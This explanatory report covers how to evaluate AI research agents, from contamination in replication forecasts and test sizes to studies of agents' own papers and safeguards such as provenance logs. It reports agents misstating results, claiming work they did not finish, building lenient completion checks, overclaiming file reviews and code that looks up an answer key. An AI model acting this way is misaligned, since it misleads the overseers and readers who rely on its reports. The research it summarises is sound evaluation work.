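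A little memory can look like good judgment. Suppose a model remembers the outcomes of a fifth of SCORE's papers, about 33 of 164, and puts 95% on the right answer for those. For all the others, it says 50%. Its Brier score is

0.2 × 0.0025 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20,

although it can't judge a single unfamiliar paper.

The trainer can check for contamination by comparing the model's scores on replication outcomes published before and after its training cutoff, or by giving it only a paper's title and asking how the replication turned out. A model that fails to recall an outcome when asked may still have learned something from it, so testing on unpublished outcomes is safer.

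### How many claims the test needs

To tell an agent that reaches the Center for Open Science's target Brier score of 0.20 from one that always says 50% and scores 0.25, the trainer needs about 125 claims under the following assumptions. Half the claims replicate, and their outcomes are independent. The better agent gives half of them a 72% chance and the others 28%, and both figures are accurate. Its squared error on any claim is then either 0.08 or 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.20. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold,

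*n* = (2.80 × 0.20 / 0.05)² ≈ 125.

Comparing two agents usually takes more claims. If the weaker agent uses the same two probabilities but assigns them less well and scores 0.25, the trainer needs about 140 claims if the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and about 275 if their errors are uncorrelated.

With only 41 claims, as in the last round of the forecasting competition, an agent whose true score is 0.20 would beat 0.25 convincingly about 36% of the time. The 95% interval around an observed 0.20 would run from 0.14 to 0.26.

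Running 125 new replications would cost about $1.25 million at the $10,000 per study assumed earlier. A cheaper option is to work with a replication project that has finished its studies but not yet published the results.

Scoring six disciplines separately at the same precision would take about 750 claims. With 40 claims in a field, the agent would need a score of about 0.14 to have an 80% chance of convincingly beating 0.25. A score of 0.14 may be close to the best possible, since some replications of true claims fail by chance. Scores by field can therefore show a serious failure, such as an agent believing every claim in economics, but they can't rank fields whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

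### Changing the evidence

Another way to reduce the influence of memory is to edit the evidence. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, took 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells. For each, they made versions of the data in which the evidence for the right answer was intact, missing or reversed.

Agents based on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. Zhang and Li then counted a correct answer only if the agent changed or qualified it when the evidence was missing, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. By that standard, accuracy was 41%. In one run, they had deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data. The agent noticed that it was missing but still answered "PECAM1" and received full marks.

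Hiding the gene names in ten tasks raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%, which suggests that the agents had sometimes relied on prior knowledge over the data. A biologist, too, might reasonably distrust a file that contradicts a textbook, but should then report the conflict.

A trainer could test judgments of papers in the same way. In one version of the invented study, 780 pupils instead of 76 produce the same r of 0.25, and the p-value changes to match, so the agent's forecast should rise. In another version, only the author names and the journal change, so the forecast should stay the same. The trainer doesn't need to pay for a replication to know whether the forecast should rise or stay the same, but wouldn't know exactly how far it should rise.

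### What agents report about their own research

An agent may judge other people's papers well and still misreport its own work. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, for unpublished ideas for follow-ups to their own papers. The scientists also set the conditions a good follow-up should meet. Nine agents then each wrote 15 papers, and a judge built on GPT-6 Astra compared each paper with its code and logs.

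None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 had at least one integrity defect. In 90 papers the description didn't match the code, 85 had numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 reported work the agent hadn't completed. GPT-6 Astra did best, with defects in 4 of its 15 papers, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 9 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 11. Every paper by the other six agents had a defect.

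The standard was strict because a paper failed if it missed any one of about 18 integrity conditions. An agent that met each condition 95% of the time would still fail on about 60% of its papers if the failures were independent. The number of papers that pass also depends on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12, while the original judge had passed 6. Both judges found the fewest defects in papers by OpenAI's agents, so the original judge's bias toward its own company's models probably doesn't explain that result.

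Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 211 reported results by hand and found 53 that the right source didn't support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported a standard deviation as if it were an average error, and another used a number from a line recording how long a step took. The other six numbers weren't in the files, which doesn't prove that the agent invented them. Careless reporting seems far more common than fabrication, though either would mislead readers who rely on the number.

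A trainer who checked reports by searching the files for each number would accept about nine in ten of the unsupported ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the results file. It certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those were right. But most of the results it couldn't certify were also right, so a trainer who penalised every uncertified number would mostly be penalising accurate reporting.

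### Claims of success without verification

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the schedule. It then built its completion check from that schedule, so the check reported that all 41 runs were complete.

In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent noticed that it hadn't met a requirement, but wrote up the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. Lee and colleagues count this as a weakness, since the agents had no time limit. A trainer should be careful about penalising this behaviour, though. GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly tried to improve a method, then reported that it still missed its target. If only successful methods earned a reward, the agent would have a reason to keep trying until one appeared to work.

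Similar problems appear in other kinds of work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studied tasks that required agents to read a set of files. The agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. Runs with such claims were also more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted.

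*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it identified overstated the agent's success. In one case, an agent had to ensure that several kinds of database table had the same indexes. After two tests passed, the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but under some conditions its code stopped before creating the indexes. The 69.3% is a share of unfaithful claims only, so it doesn't show how often agents' reports are wrong.

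An agent can also collect evidence and then ignore it. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, analysed more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific areas. Agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the records, and revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26%. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, all now well behind the frontier, so newer models may do better. A language model classified the agents' steps from their written records, so it would miss any reasoning that an agent didn't write down.

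### Checking by reading and by running code

*A Society of AI Scientists*, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, is the largest study of agents checking each other's work. It put 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories on a shared preprint server for twelve weeks. Maier (2026) summarises the results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

Agents that reviewed only the text could hardly tell flawed papers from corrected ones. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed papers, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. If an objection counts as a rejection, they accepted 6 of 16 corrected papers and 5 of 16 flawed ones, which gives a Youden's *J* of about 0.06. Using these reviews as rewards would teach the agent very little.

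Running or reading the code worked better. An agent editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, and another replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. In a larger exercise, an editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. The headline conclusion failed in 77 of 156 tests of major criticisms and 24 of 120 tests of minor ones. Nobody could have known from the text that about half of the major criticisms didn't overturn the result.

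Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. That finding comes from ratings by two Gemini models that read only the papers' text, and the same study found that all 21 text-only judging set-ups it tried failed a simple check with scrambled words. According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage also came entirely from one laboratory, which used a structured replication procedure. Papers from the other 34 laboratories didn't differ significantly from the human ones.

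The agents also misread null results. In 68% of 552 abstracts with null results, they treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect. Only 22.6% of their studies reported support for the main hypothesis, so this literature was far less tilted towards positive findings than usual, but publishing null results doesn't help much if the agents misinterpret them. The forecasting test should therefore include some small, inconclusive studies alongside its null results, for which "cannot tell" is the right verdict.

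### How AI papers return as evidence

An unverified paper, like any other paper, can influence later agents through training text, retrieval and rewards. Chauhan compares this with model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose the rarer parts of the original data. In science, the parts at risk would be null results, failed replications and caveats.

Repetition can mislead an agent even if every new paper is accurate. Suppose five agents reanalyse the 76 pupils' scores and each publishes a paper saying that the programme works. A later agent finds six positive papers, all based on the same scores. With a prior probability of 30% and the 30% false-positive rate used in an earlier example, one positive study should raise the probability that the programme works to 42%. If the agent treats all six papers as independent, it will raise the probability to 90% without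 any data from new pupils.

Some systems already let agents build on each other's papers. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes a server where agent laboratories upload their work and retrieve that of earlier agents. GenRxiv, an archive for AI-generated research, asks authors to confirm that they have checked their work for accuracy, but doesn't require them to disclose what the AI did. An agent that later finds such a paper may be unable to tell that it came from a machine or how carefully anyone checked it.

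It's still unclear how much damage this does. Chauhan doesn't claim that current systems have already caused all the failures the paper describes. In the study of 936 agents, chains of citations were no deeper than expected by chance, so errors may not have spread far. They could spread further if agents became better at building on earlier results.

### Which safeguards people have tried

Provenance records link each reported number to the run that produced it. The 936 agents kept such records for 1.92 million numbers, and when other agents recalculated headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes a similar approach in a notebook shared by people and agents, though one of its authors owns the company that develops the notebook. Provenance records would catch most of the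 misplaced numbers in the *Into the Unknown* papers, but they would not show that a correctly recorded result came from too small a sample.

Evaluators can also use stored research logs to check what the agent planned and which attempts it left out. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the agent had to save its plans before running the experiments that used them, and it could add to its records but not rewrite them. A single program regenerated the reported numbers, tables and figures without calling an AI model. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) tried a protocol that ties every change in an agent's belief to a specific piece of evidence. Agents that only planned their work moved from tests to evidence to new hypotheses without ever stating an updated belief.

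Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, wants research software to save prompts, outputs, settings and decisions automatically, so that no one has to remember to log them. Mo notes that no major journal requires researchers to submit such records. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes a smaller experiment called MoltJournal, a preprint server for agents that publicly logs every submission, review and decision.

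*Beyond Natural Language* (2026) discusses a record format for agents that can store a reported improvement alongside a later experiment in which the improvement disappeared. An agent that retrieved the record would see both results, whereas a search for papers might return only the successful one. For existing papers, *Beyond the Text* (2026) combines code inspection with an attempt to reproduce the results, because code can produce the reported numbers without following the paper's method.

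Databases of null results are the least tested of these safeguards. Chauhan proposes using them to train and inform AI research agents, and requiring developers to disclose what scientific text their models learned from. Tomašev and colleagues discuss markets for scientific data in which negative results would have a price, which could give laboratories a reason to share them. In the study of 936 agents, negative results received as many citations as positive ones once they earned the same credit, so incentives can change what agents publish and cite. But none of these projects trained an agent with and without a null-result database and compared the two on unpublished replications, so the size of the benefit is unknown.
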